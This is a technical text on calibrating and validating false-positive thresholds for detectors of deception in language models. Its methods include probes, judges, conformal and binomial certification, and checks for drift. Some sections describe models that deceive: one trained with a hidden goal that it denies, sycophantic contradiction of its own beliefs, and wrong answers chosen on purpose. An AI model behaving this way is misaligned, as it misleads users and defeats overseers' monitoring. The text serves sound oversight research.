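In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two probes, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, on responses containing falsehoods that were not meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the responses in which the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only" or recited a line for a rehearsal, such as a student's excuse that a grandmother had needed surgery. FPRs were lower, below 36%, when the model paraphrased or translated someone else's deceptive words or spoke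 as an alien new to Earth. When the model answered in the voice of a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other flagged 4%. These results concern two probes on one model, and other detectors may do better. But they show that a detector with an FPR near 1% on everyday instructions can have an FPR near 100% on a particular kind of honest text.

Difficult content of this sort should be its own stratum, a subset with its own sample and reported FPR. Suppose 2% of an operator's traffic is fiction, and the detector flags 30% of the fiction and 0.4% of everything else. The overall FPR is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% = 0.99%, which looks fine, but more than half of the false alarms come from fiction, and people who write stories with the model will have 30% of those responses flagged. If 20% of another operator's traffic is fiction, the same detector at the same threshold has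 an overall FPR of 6.3%, which that operator can calculate only from the two separate rates.

A random sample of 10,000 responses from the first operator would include only about 200 pieces of fiction, so it makes sense to collect more. Pooling the extra fiction with the rest would inflate the overall FPR, so the tester has to weight each stratum by its share of traffic, as in the calculation above.

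A stratum also stops being a fair test once the developer has trained on similar material. After Levy added fiction to the training data as an example of honest text, the probe stopped firing on fiction but still fired on reasoning problems. A developer who fixes false positives on the known strata therefore needs new kinds of honest text to test on.

### Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie

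The figures for fiction and role-play assume that a character's false statements are honest, but researchers disagree about this. Von Klinski and colleagues count them as lies because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. They define lying relative to what the model believes in its default role as an assistant, so a model that plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round is lying. Gupta and colleagues label their sarcastic and recited falsehoods honest because the model is visibly not trying to fool the user. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether role-playing a deceptive character is strategic deception. They add that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, in which case a false statement might be sincere.

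Whether a probe flags a denial can depend heavily on the model's persona. *Telling FIBS* describes a model trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. It denies to both groups that it has a hidden goal. At a 2% FPR, a probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. The probe may be missing lies to free users, or the model may believe its denial when it talks to them.

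Including role-played falsehoods in the control set can change the FPR a great deal. If a detector flags 180 of 300 role-played falsehoods and 97 of the other 9,700 responses, the FPR is 2.77% with the falsehoods included and 1% without them.

| Role-played falsehoods count as | False alarms | Honest responses | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 277 | 10,000 | 2.8% |
| Lies | 97 | 9,700 | 1.0% |

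If the stories count as honest, the tester needs a stricter threshold to get back to a 1% false-positive rate, and the detector will catch fewer lies elsewhere. If they count as lies, the 180 alarms count as correct detections, and people will spend most of their reviewing time on stories.

For monitoring, a reasonable rule is to ask whether the reader knows about the role. When a user asks for a villain's speech, nobody is misled, so an alarm wastes attention. When an operator's hidden system prompt gives the model a persona that makes false claims to customers, von Klinski and colleagues' argument applies in full. The tester should choose the rule before scoring anything, apply it to both the lies in the test set and the control data, and report the FPR under both definitions if the rates differ much.

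### Lies hidden in the control data

The tester presumes that ordinary responses are honest, but nobody has verified this, and some probably aren't. *Telling FIBS* includes 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. The researchers sampled answers to these questions, without training or instructing the models to lie, until they had at least 100 deceptive and 100 truthful ones.

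More mundane requests can have the same effect. Hopkins and colleagues asked models a multiple-choice question about the fastest way to crack passwords. In their example, a model answered correctly when playing a security expert, but chose a wrong answer after the user mentioned wanting to read a boss's email. This would look like an ordinary mistake in a traffic log. They also found that models contradicted their own stated beliefs to agree with users' incorrect views in a significant minority of cases.

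Careful labelling reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Telling FIBS* estimates that 0.74% of the labels in its training dataset are still wrong after extensive filtering by judge models. That rate is low for most purposes, but it is nearly as large as a 1% FPR target. Matched honest responses can also be mislabelled. When Cooney and colleagues used a model to check a public dataset of answers to hazardous questions, its judgement differed from the label on 13% of the responses marked honest.

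A small number of hidden lies can shift the threshold noticeably. Suppose 50 of 10,000 control responses, or 0.5%, are lies, and all of them score high. The tester aims for a 1% FPR by setting the threshold so that 100 responses raise an alarm. But 50 of the 100 are lies, so only 50 of the 9,950 honest responses raise an alarm, and the true FPR is about 0.5%. In the earlier example with equal spreads, this stricter threshold lowers recall from 50% to about 40%, which is close to the worst case for this number of lies. If the hidden lies score like the other lies in that example, only about half of them exceed the threshold, the true FPR is about 0.8%, and recall is about 46%.

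The damage grows quickly as hidden lies become more common. If they make up 2% of the control set and all score above every honest response, a threshold that flags 1% of the set misses half of those lies and flags no honest responses. Contamination also penalises good detectors. A detector that ranks all the hidden lies at the top gets too strict a threshold, while one that ranks them at the bottom gets nearly the right one. Comparing their recall at a nominal 1% FPR therefore understates the better detector's lead.

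Lies in the control data have little effect on the measured FPR unless they score above or near the threshold, so the most efficient check is to review the top-scoring control responses. A reviewer can ask the model the same question several times in neutral terms and see whether it contradicts the original answer, or compare an agent's claims with its logs. Some cases will stay unresolved, such as praise for a user's mediocre poem, which may or may not contradict what the model believes. The tester can calculate the FPR twice, counting the unresolved cases first as honest and then as lies. It also helps if reviewers don't know the scores, since a high score could lead them to label a doubtful response a lie.

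What the tester does with the reviewed items matters as much as the review. It is tempting to delete all the top-scoring responses as suspicious and set the threshold on the rest, but this throws out the false alarms that the control set is supposed to measure. With the same 10,000 responses and 50 high-scoring lies, the results are:

| Treatment of the 100 top-scoring responses | Honest responses above the new threshold | True FPR |
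|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 50 of 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Remove only the 50 confirmed lies | 99 of 9,950 | 1.0% |
| Delete all 100 | 149 of 9,950 | 1.5% |

In the last row, 9,900 responses remain, and the new threshold flags 99 of them. It would also flag the 50 honest responses that the tester deleted. If the control set had contained no lies, deleting the top 100 would have doubled the true FPR to 2%. Cleaning the data with a judge model carries a similar risk, because a judge that mistakes fiction for lying will delete fiction that the detector also wrongly flags.

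*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses the safer procedure for outlier detection generally, not just lie detection. People label a limited number of the highest-scoring items and remove only confirmed outliers. The false-alarm rate then stays approximately within its target if the set contains many normal items and the number labelled is at most the target rate times one more than the size of the set. With 10,000 responses and a 1% target, people can label up to 100. The procedure may miss some outliers, which makes the threshold too strict but does not cause extra false alarms.

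The tester can estimate how many lies the whole control set contains by having reviewers check a random sample. Checking only the top-scoring responses would miss any lies the detector scored low. Ruling out even a small share of lies takes a lot of reviewing. If reviewers find no lies in 600 randomly chosen responses, the true share could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. The estimate also depends on whether reviewers can recognise a lie, which the tester can check by mixing a few known lies into the sample.

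## Setting the threshold: alarm unit, procedure and sample size

Before setting a threshold, the tester has to decide what a single alarm covers. This alarm unit may be a token, a response, a turn, a conversation or a whole task, and the same detector can have a very different false-positive rate (FPR) for each. The unit should usually be whatever a reviewer opens when an alarm goes off. If reviewers read the whole conversation after any alarm, five flagged turns in one conversation take about as much time to review as one, so the unit should be the conversation. If each flagged turn goes to a different reviewer as a separate ticket, the unit should be the turn.

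### How false alarms compound

Suppose a detector scores every turn, and each honest turn has probability p of raising a false alarm. An honest conversation of n turns raises no alarm only if none of its turns exceeds the threshold. If the turns are independent, the probability of that is (1 − p)^n, so the FPR per conversation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| FPR per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
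| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Turns in real conversations are rarely independent, because a topic or persona often lasts for the whole conversation. For example, 1,000 honest conversations of ten turns each might have false alarms on 500 of the 10,000 turns. The share of conversations with an alarm is then 5% if the alarms all fall in the same 50 conversations, and 50% if no conversation has more than one. Gao notes that if nothing is known about the dependence between turns, the FPR per conversation can be anything from p to np, capped at 100%, where p is the FPR per turn and n is the number of turns.

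The simplest remedy is to score whole conversations. The tester gives each control conversation the highest score of any of its turns and uses these scores to set the threshold. The highest score exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one turn's score does, so the tester doesn't have to assume anything about how turns depend on each other. The control conversations should be about as long as those the detector will monitor.

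Retries also give a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. In Gao's test on planted instructions, a group of ten attempts counted towards both the FPR and recall if it contained a safe attempt that raised a false alarm and an unsafe attempt that the monitor caught. The results varied sharply depending on whether Gao counted one, three, five or ten attempts. A system that stops at the first alarm would need a separate test, because stopping prevents the later attempts.

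### Reading a result that mixes units

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 18.9% of the runs with falsification at the threshold that 1% of neutral turns exceeded. Judging the probe as a monitor of whole runs also requires the share of honest runs it flagged at that threshold.

Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% FPR per turn would become about 15% per run, and without independence it could be anywhere from 1% to 16%. The AUROC narrows this down. The inequality from the discussion of AUROC, A ≤ 1 − f(1 − r), can be rearranged to limit the FPR:

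f ≤ (1 − A)/(1 − r).

If the AUROC of 0.979 was computed from the same run scores as the 18.9% recall, f is at most 0.021/0.811, or about 2.6%. The probe then flagged at most 7 of the 295 runs without falsification, compared with about 44 expected if false alarms were independent. Either the false alarms cluster in a few runs, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold scored higher than the turns in those 295 runs.

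At the 2% threshold, where recall was 56.8%, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the FPR per run (the share of honest runs flagged). At the 5% threshold, recall was 100%, so the denominator is zero and the FPR per run can't be bounded from the AUROC.

The benchmark also has a combined detector, which raises an alarm when any of its three probes, for falsification, concealment and equivocation, does. Running detectors in parallel compounds false alarms just as adding turns does. If each probe flags 2% of neutral turns, the combination flags between 2% and 6%. At the 2% setting, the falsification probe alone caught 21 of 37 runs, but the combined detector caught only 14 of 39. Those 39 runs include the same 37, so a combination with unchanged thresholds would have caught at least 21. The researchers must have used stricter thresholds for the combination, presumably to keep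 its overall FPR at 2%, and these lost more recall than the two extra probes added.

### A threshold set on pooled tokens

Units can also get mixed up in code. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent mistake of this kind in the code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled across all the control responses, so 1% of honest tokens, not 1% of honest responses, scored above it. Correcting this lowered recall from 96% to 73.2%.

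Cooney and colleagues say that one might not expect the difference to matter much, but add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves found thresholds to be very unstable, with small changes such as the choice of layer causing large swings in recall. Cooney and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai, one of Goldowsky-Dill's co-authors, for discussions and feedback. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

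An invented example shows how pooling can make a threshold too low. A control set has 1,000 honest responses:

- 970 are long, with 200 tokens each. In every one, 4 tokens score 2 and the other 196 score 0, so the average is 0.04.
- 30 are short, with 4 tokens each. Their averages are 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and so on up to 6.0, and within each response all the tokens have the same score.

The short responses make up 3% of the responses but only 120 of the 194,120 tokens, or 0.06%. They hardly affect the pool, so the long responses determine its 99th percentile, which is 2. All 30 short responses have averages above 2, so the detector flags 3% of honest responses. A threshold set on the averages would be 5.0, which only the ten highest averages exceed.

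Now add 100 lies, of which 70 have averages above 5, 25 have averages between 2 and 5, and 5 have averages below 2.

| Threshold set on | Threshold | Honest responses flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tokens | 2 | 3% | 95% |
| Response averages | 5 | 1% | 70% |

Cooney and colleagues do not say why the original threshold was too low. Short responses are a plausible cause, since Alpaca includes many tasks with answers of a word or two. The corrected threshold was higher, so the 96% recall was measured at an FPR above 1%.

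Pooling can also make a threshold too high. If every response has 100 tokens with independent standard normal scores, the 99th percentile of the token scores is 2.33. Averages over 100 tokens vary a tenth as much, so their 99th percentile is 0.23. Applied to these averages, the pooled threshold would flag almost no honest responses and miss many lies. Counting the control responses that exceed the threshold can reveal both errors. If the target is 1% of 1,000 responses and the count is 30 or 0, the threshold probably comes from the wrong unit or the wrong formula.

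### The procedure step by step

1. Freeze the detector. This includes its weights, the layer it reads, any judge prompt and the rule for combining token or turn scores. Fix the alarm unit, the target FPR and the confidence level at the same time.
2. Collect honest control units that played no part in training the detector, with only one unit from each independent source.
3. Give each unit a single score, using exactly the code that will run in deployment.
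4. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
5. Choose a rank from the number of units, the target FPR and the confidence level, without looking at the scores. The score at that rank is the threshold.
6. Raise an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold, so that a tie with it raises none.
7. Save the threshold before scoring any of the test data.
8. Score new honest units and the test lies once, and report the FPR and recall at the saved threshold.

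Gao's audit follows nearly the same order and stores cryptographic hashes of the models, features and thresholds, so anyone can check whether they changed later.

The second step is easy to get wrong because one source can produce many scores. Ten replies to the same prompt, or ten turns of one conversation, tend to score high or low together, so they carry less information than ten unrelated replies. In Gao's test data for browser agents, 2,237 scored steps came from 173 runs, and the negative cases came from only 28 independent task templates. Treating the steps as independent would greatly overstate how much the tester knew about rare false alarms.

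The last step needs new data because the control scores determined the threshold, which fixes in advance the share of them above it. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) gives a small example in its test of an attack that guesses whether a language model ever stored a particular record. The threshold was the second-highest of 40 control scores, so one of the 40 (2.5%) exceeded it. Of 40 new control cases, three (7.5%) exceeded it. This difference does not indicate a problem, because with so few control cases, three or more false alarms among 40 new ones would occur about 31% of the time by chance.

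### Choosing the rank

Suppose the tester has n independent control units and uses the r-th highest score as the threshold, so r − 1 scores exceed it. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. Let α be the target FPR and t the ideal threshold, the score that exactly a share α of all honest units exceed. The tester doesn't know t, but the actual FPR is above α only if the chosen threshold is below t.

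The chosen threshold is below t only if at most r − 1 control scores are above t. Each control score is above t with probability α, so the number of such scores follows a binomial distribution. Therefore

P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. The tester picks the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, the accepted risk of exceeding the target. A δ of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence, and a threshold chosen this way is certified for the target FPR at that confidence. The formula works whatever the distribution of the scores, provided that the control units are independent draws from the same honest traffic as the units the detector will score in use.

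*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) builds this calculation into an algorithm that works with any classifier that outputs scores. The defaults are a 5% target FPR and a 5% risk of exceeding it. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates the algorithm with both defaults set to 10%. A tester who wants a 1% FPR has to change the target in either version.

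The highest control score is the strictest threshold that the rule can choose. If even that score is not strict enough, no lower one can be, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, so there is a minimum number of control units. With r = 1, the sum has only one term, (1 − α)^n, which is the probability that all n control units score at or below t. Requiring it to be at most δ gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

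| Target FPR | Minimum control units at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a tester who stops there gets lower recall. The next table is for a 1% target at 95% confidence. Its last column uses the earlier equal-spread example, where recall at exactly 1% FPR is 50%.

| Control units | Units allowed above the threshold | Average actual FPR | Recall at that FPR |
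|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.70% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 47% |

With few control units, the rule has to leave a wide safety margin, so the actual FPR is usually far below the target. This partly explains why Gao's monitors for high-stakes inputs were so far below their 5% target. Gao had 69 control units for them, so the threshold had to be the highest control score, which gives an average FPR of about 1.4%. For refusals, Gao had 372 units, so 11 could exceed the threshold.

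The minimums also show why scoring whole conversations is better than setting a strict threshold per turn. Suppose the target is a 1% FPR per conversation and each conversation has ten turns. A tester who scores conversations needs at least 299 of them. A tester who scores turns, without knowing how they depend on each other, needs an FPR of 0.1% per turn, since 10 × 0.1% = 1%. That requires at least 2,995 independent turns, each from a different conversation.

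The confidence level applies to one threshold at a time. If a tester sets thresholds for 20 detectors at 95% confidence, about one could be expected to exceed its target FPR. Dividing the 5% risk by 20 restores 95% confidence for the whole group, but raises the minimum sample size for a 1% target from 299 to 597 honest responses. The guarantee also applies to honest traffic as a whole, not to each type of response within it. For example, if a random sample of 10,000 responses includes about 200 pieces of fiction, those are too few to certify a 1% FPR for fiction.

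### The plain percentile and the conformal rank

Most testers use a simpler method, setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the control scores. With 1,000 control units, 10 exceed the threshold and the FPR on the control set is exactly 1%. But the actual FPR has a 58% chance of being above 1% and a 95% chance of being between about 0.55% and 1.83%. Similarly, Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with about 500 control cases each and found that only about half of the thresholds met a 5% target. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

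*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a paper on activation probes as risk detectors, uses a plain percentile to limit missed cases instead of false alarms. Its threshold is the fifth percentile of the scores of 595 harmful examples, so about 95% of them score above it, and the paper applies the same threshold to other datasets. The paper states that its confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing the threshold. That is a reasonable way to report a plain percentile, though readers may miss the qualification. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* includes this uncertainty for its detection rates by repeatedly redrawing the control cases and setting a new threshold each time.

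Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to set error rates, provides another rule. If n control units and one new honest unit come from the same source, the new unit is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks among them. Its score exceeds the r-th highest control score only if it ranks among the top r, which has probability r/(n + 1). The tester therefore sets the threshold at the r-th highest control score, using the largest r for which r/(n + 1) is at most α. For a 1% target, 99 control units are enough.

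That guarantee limits only the average FPR over many possible control sets, and the rate from any one set is a single random draw (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026). Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, used the conformal rank for detectors of coordinated snooping on a web service. They took the highest score in each of 299 harmless streams of requests and set the threshold at the third-highest of these, for a target FPR of 1%. If the streams are independent, the actual FPR has a 42% chance of exceeding 1%. They would have needed to set the threshold at the highest score to be 95% confident that the FPR was at most 1%. They also caution that their guarantee covers one alarm decision per complete stream, for streams of comparable length.

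The three rules compare as follows for 1,000 control units and a 1% target, again with recall from the equal-spread example:

| Rule | Units above the threshold | Average actual FPR | Chance that actual FPR exceeds 1% | Recall at average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentile | 10 | 1.10% | 58% | 51% |
| Conformal rank | 9 | 1.00% | 46% | 50% |
| 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 3% | 40% |

The stricter rule lowers recall by about ten points here, and whether that is acceptable depends on what a false alarm does. If an alarm blocks a user's request, or if reviewers can't handle more than a fixed number, the tester should certify the threshold. If an alarm only adds a few minutes of reading, an FPR of 1.5% instead of 1% may do little harm, and a plain percentile with a valid confidence interval is enough. The conformal rank makes most sense for a team that sets a new threshold every week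 from new control data, because weeks with a high FPR and weeks with a low one average out. A team that keeps one threshold for a year has only one draw, so nothing averages out. The conformal guarantee on the average FPR also requires only that the units be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, while the 95% guarantee requires them to be independent.

Sample sizes recommended in other fields can be too small for a low false-positive target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points, because the error rate then typically falls between 8% and 12% for a 10% target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of that rate as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target and n is the number of calibration points. With 1,000 points, the standard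 deviation is about 0.95 percentage points for a 10% target, roughly a tenth of the target, but 0.31 points for a 1% target, nearly a third of the target. Reducing it to a tenth of the 1% target would take about 10,000 points.

### Tied scores

A judge that grades from 0 to 10 gives many responses the same score. Suppose it grades 1,000 honest control responses, and 6 get a 10, 14 get a 9 and 30 get an 8. The lowest FPRs available are then 0%, 0.6%, 2% and 5%. The plain percentile threshold for a 1% FPR is the 11th-highest score, which is 9. Flagging only scores above 9 gives 6 false positives, while flagging scores of 9 or more gives 20, twice the 10 allowed.

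The strict comparison is also safe for the certified rule. Gao shows that ties make the rule more conservative but never break its guarantee. Raising an alarm for scores equal to the threshold is an easy mistake, however. Gao's own software originally did this, and the error was found and corrected in a check before submission. The results did not change because no test score equalled a threshold.

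Ties can leave a detector with no usable certified threshold. At 95% confidence and a 1% target, with 1,000 control responses, at most 4 may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score, which is 10 in the example. No response can score above 10, so the detector would never raise an alarm. More control data may solve this. If 60 of 10,000 control responses (0.6%) scored 10, that would be fewer than the 83 allowed, and the detector could raise an alarm on every 10. If more data doesn't solve it, the judge needs a finer scale. The tester could create one by averaging several gradings of each response, as long as this is done the same way when setting the threshold and when using the detector.

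### Zero false alarms and too little data

A report that says "no false alarms" means little without the number of honest units. If the actual FPR is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent units is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after zero false alarms in n units, the FPR could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence:

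| Honest units with no false alarm | FPR could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One false alarm raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. To show an FPR below 1%, the tester needs about 300 units with no false alarms, 475 with one or 630 with two. The rule does not hold if the tester tried several detectors on the same units and reported the one with no false alarms.

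When the control set is smaller than the minimum for the target, evaluators should report that no threshold can be certified. Gao did this for browser agents, with only 23 of the 29 independent control units needed for a 10% target. The software set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao does not count this as a 0% FPR, since a monitor that is switched off would also raise no false alarms.

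In that situation, the tester has three options. The first is to report the lowest FPR that can be certified from the data, 1 − δ^(1/n), which is 12.2% for 23 units at 95% confidence. The second is to accept a lower confidence level, since certifying a 1% target takes 230 units at 90% confidence and 161 at 80%. The tester must choose this level before seeing the scores. The third is to report recall at a plain percentile and label the threshold as uncertified.

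Assuming that honest scores follow a normal curve is a riskier way to fill the gap. Suppose 2% of honest responses are fiction, with a mean score of 5, and the other 98% have a mean score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A normal curve fitted to the whole set has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.22, which puts the 1% threshold at 2.94. About 98% of the fiction scores above that, so the actual FPR is 2.1%, more than twice the target. A small control set might contain only one or two pieces of fiction, too few to show that the curve doesn't fit.

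## Checking that the false-positive rate holds on new data

A certified threshold protects against an unlucky sample of control items, but the order-statistic bound behind it assumes that the honest items scored later come from the same population. If they don't, collecting more control items from the old population won't help.

In the equal-spread example, the threshold is set for a 1% FPR. If users start asking for a different mix of tasks and the mean honest score rises from 0 to 0.5, or half a standard deviation, the FPR becomes 3.4%. A rise to 1 would make it 9.2%. If the scores of lies rise by the same amount, AUROC stays at 0.95, and recall at the old threshold rises from 50% to 69% in the milder case. A tester who looks only at AUROC and recall would therefore think the detector works well on the new traffic.

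### Three ways to fail

A poor result on new data can have three causes:

| Cause | FPR on new honest items | Recall | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few control items | No certified threshold, or an FPR far below the target | Low, because the threshold is very strict | More control data |
| Poor separation of lies from honest items | Within the target | Low at any acceptable threshold | A better detector |
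| Honest scores have risen | Above the target by more than chance explains | Can look good | New control data and a new threshold |

Gao's audit contains an example of each. The browser-agent monitors had too few control units for any threshold. The activation monitor for refusals had enough and stayed within its 5% false-positive target, but it caught only 72% of refusals. A looser, uncertified threshold for the same target raised this only to 75%, so the main problem was poor separation. The monitors for planted instructions had enough control data but still raised too many false alarms.

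Scores on honest responses can also fall. The FPR then drops below the target, and the detector misses lies it could have caught. This can go unnoticed for a long time because people don't complain about too few false alarms.

### A certified threshold that failed

The planted-instruction test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Each case was a group of up to ten attempts, and it counted as a false alarm if even one safe attempt scored above the threshold.

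Gao set the activation monitor's threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 control scores. That choice certified, with 95% confidence, that at most 8.9% of new cases would raise a false alarm. But in the test, the monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). The monitor that used visible information and the one that combined it with activations each flagged 15.

Both the threshold and the test result depend on limited samples, so the tester has to check whether chance could explain the gap. One way is to rank all 175 scores together. If the control and test cases come from the same population, every ordering is equally likely. Control cases make up 57% of the total, so they should take about 10 of the top 18 places. The 18 scores above the threshold included only 4 from control cases, and the other 14 came from test cases. The probability of 4 or fewer control scores in the top 18 is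 about 0.17%, which matches the figure Gao computes from a beta-binomial distribution.

The same calculation works for any threshold check. With n control units, m new honest units, a threshold at the r-th highest control score and k new units above it, let s = r − 1 + k. The probability of k or more false alarms by chance is

P = Σ C(n, i) × C(m, s − i) / C(n + m, s), summed over i from 0 to r − 1.

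This assumes that the units are independent, which is doubtful here. Gao kept all cases built on the same user task in the same part of the data, and those cases may well get similar scores. If they do, chance is a more likely explanation than the 0.17% figure implies. But the certificate also assumes independence, so it would be unsound either way.

The size of the failure also depended on how many attempts per case Gao counted. When Gao counted only the first one, three or five attempts and set new thresholds, the visible-information monitor's FPR was between 9% and 13%, compared with 20% for all ten. The failure occurred even though the control and test tasks came from one benchmark and the agent, monitor and threshold were all frozen. Real traffic can differ from control data much more than these test tasks did.

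Alarms also seem to have been concentrated in tasks set in the workplace chat app Slack, one of the benchmark's four task groups. This evidence comes from the stricter threshold for a 5% target, so it doesn't explain the 18.7%. At that threshold, the visible-information monitor raised two false alarms, both in Slack tasks, which is 14.3% of the Slack cases but 2.7% of all cases. Every correct detection was also in a Slack task. Two false alarms are weak evidence, since both would be in Slack tasks about 3% of the time by chance.

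The refusal thresholds passed a similar check. Of the 969 test requests, 207 were also in the training data, which could have made the test too easy. On the other 762, the activation monitor's FPR at the 10% target was 6.4%, slightly lower than the 8.7% for all requests.

### Fixing recall and letting the false-positive rate float

Some uses of a lie detector call for a fixed recall instead of a fixed FPR. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026) uses a detector to decide who labels the data for preference learning, in which a model learns from labels that mark the better of two responses. A simulated expert scores the responses that the detector flags, and a cheaper simulated labeller scores the rest. When a lie escapes the detector, the cheaper labeller prefers it to the truth about 73% of the time, so missed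 lies teach the model to lie. False alarms only add to the expert's work, so it makes sense to choose the threshold for high recall and accept whatever FPR results.

The detector was a linear probe on the model's middle layer at the last token of the response. The researchers tested it on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion, setting thresholds for recalls from 60% to 99%. The main dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 scenarios, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In each scenario, the system prompt contains sensitive facts, such as a data breach, and the user asks a question that touches on them. The deceptive responses include misleading omissions as well as lies.

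In the basic experiment, the researchers trained and used the probe on DolusChat. In other experiments, they trained it on Ren and colleagues' MASK scenarios, or on DolusChat responses written by other models, to see how it performs without labelled examples from the intended setting.

| Probe trained on | Used on | Model | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | DolusChat | Models above 1 billion parameters | 90% | Under 3% |
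| MASK | DolusChat | Qwen | 90% | Over 30% |
| MASK | DolusChat | Llama 8B | 99% | About 50% |
| Other models' DolusChat responses | The model's own responses | Llama 8B | High | Over 50% |

The Llama probes trained on MASK transferred better than the Qwen ones but still produced more false alarms than probes trained on DolusChat. Probes trained on scenarios in which the model insists on a falsehood after a challenge had much higher FPRs than those trained on scenarios in which it denies facts from its system prompt. The system-prompt scenarios are closer to DolusChat, which may be why they worked better. At 70 billion parameters, training the probe on the model's own responses fixed most of the problem caused by the mismatch between writers, and the FPR stayed low up to 90% recall.

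FPR at fixed recall is the share of honest items a detector flags when it catches a given share of lies. It is useful when misses are the main concern, and it shows poor separation clearly. But it can make a detector sound worse than recall at a fixed FPR does. If scores are normal with equal spreads, the earlier detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has 99% recall at 50% FPR and 50% recall at 1% FPR. Under the same assumption, 90% recall at 3% FPR corresponds to 80% recall at 1% FPR, and 90% recall at 30% FPR corresponds to only 30% recall at 1% FPR.

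Fixing recall also hides whether an old threshold still works. If every score on the new data rises by the same amount, the threshold for 90% recall rises with them and the FPR doesn't change, but a monitor that kept its old threshold would raise more false alarms. To detect this, the tester has to apply the saved threshold to new honest items. This requires no lies, whereas choosing a threshold for 90% recall requires labelled lies from the new setting. Even with those labels, overall recall can hide which lies the detector misses. On DolusChat, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe flagged at most 9% of the deceptive responses that models gave without being told to deceive.

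How much a high FPR matters depends on how the detector is used. The final models were about as honest with the MASK probes as with the DolusChat ones, particularly at high recall, so the false alarms mostly meant extra labelling. A detector with a 30% FPR that monitored 10,000 honest responses a day would raise 3,000 false alarms daily.

### Checks on a saved threshold

The simplest check is to score a second control set from another source at the saved threshold. The second set should differ from the first in ways that future traffic might. For example, if the first came from one month's logs, the second could come from another month or another customer.

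If the two sets are the same size and come from the same population, each of the highest scores is equally likely to come from either set. Suppose each set has 1,000 responses and 10 from the first exceed the threshold. By chance alone, 20 or more from the second set would exceed it about 5% of the time, so sets of this size are barely large enough to detect a doubling of the FPR. With 10,000 responses in each set and 100 from the first above the threshold, there would be about a 5% chance that 126 or more from the second set would exceed it.

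If the second set has too many false alarms and resembles real use more closely than the first, the tester should set a new threshold on the second set alone and then check it on a third. A threshold set on the two sets combined gives the intended false-positive rate only for traffic with the same mixture.

The tester should also break down the FPR by language, topic and length, because it can vary widely. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for detectors of AI-written text at a 1% FPR on benchmark human text, then scored web pages archived before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI. Pangram's open detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The detector had one threshold for English and one for other languages, and the researchers used the English one for mixed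 pages. False alarms clustered by website, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. Hidden AI text probably wasn't the cause, since Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period.

Small groups make these breakdowns noisy. A group of 300 honest responses should have about 3 false alarms at a 1% FPR. If the tester compares 20 such groups and wants at most a 5% chance of any false warning, a group must have at least 10 false alarms, a rate of 3.3%, to trigger a warning. Choosing a few groups in advance and collecting more data for each is better. Counting false alarms by user, template or document source also helps, since most of them may come from just one.

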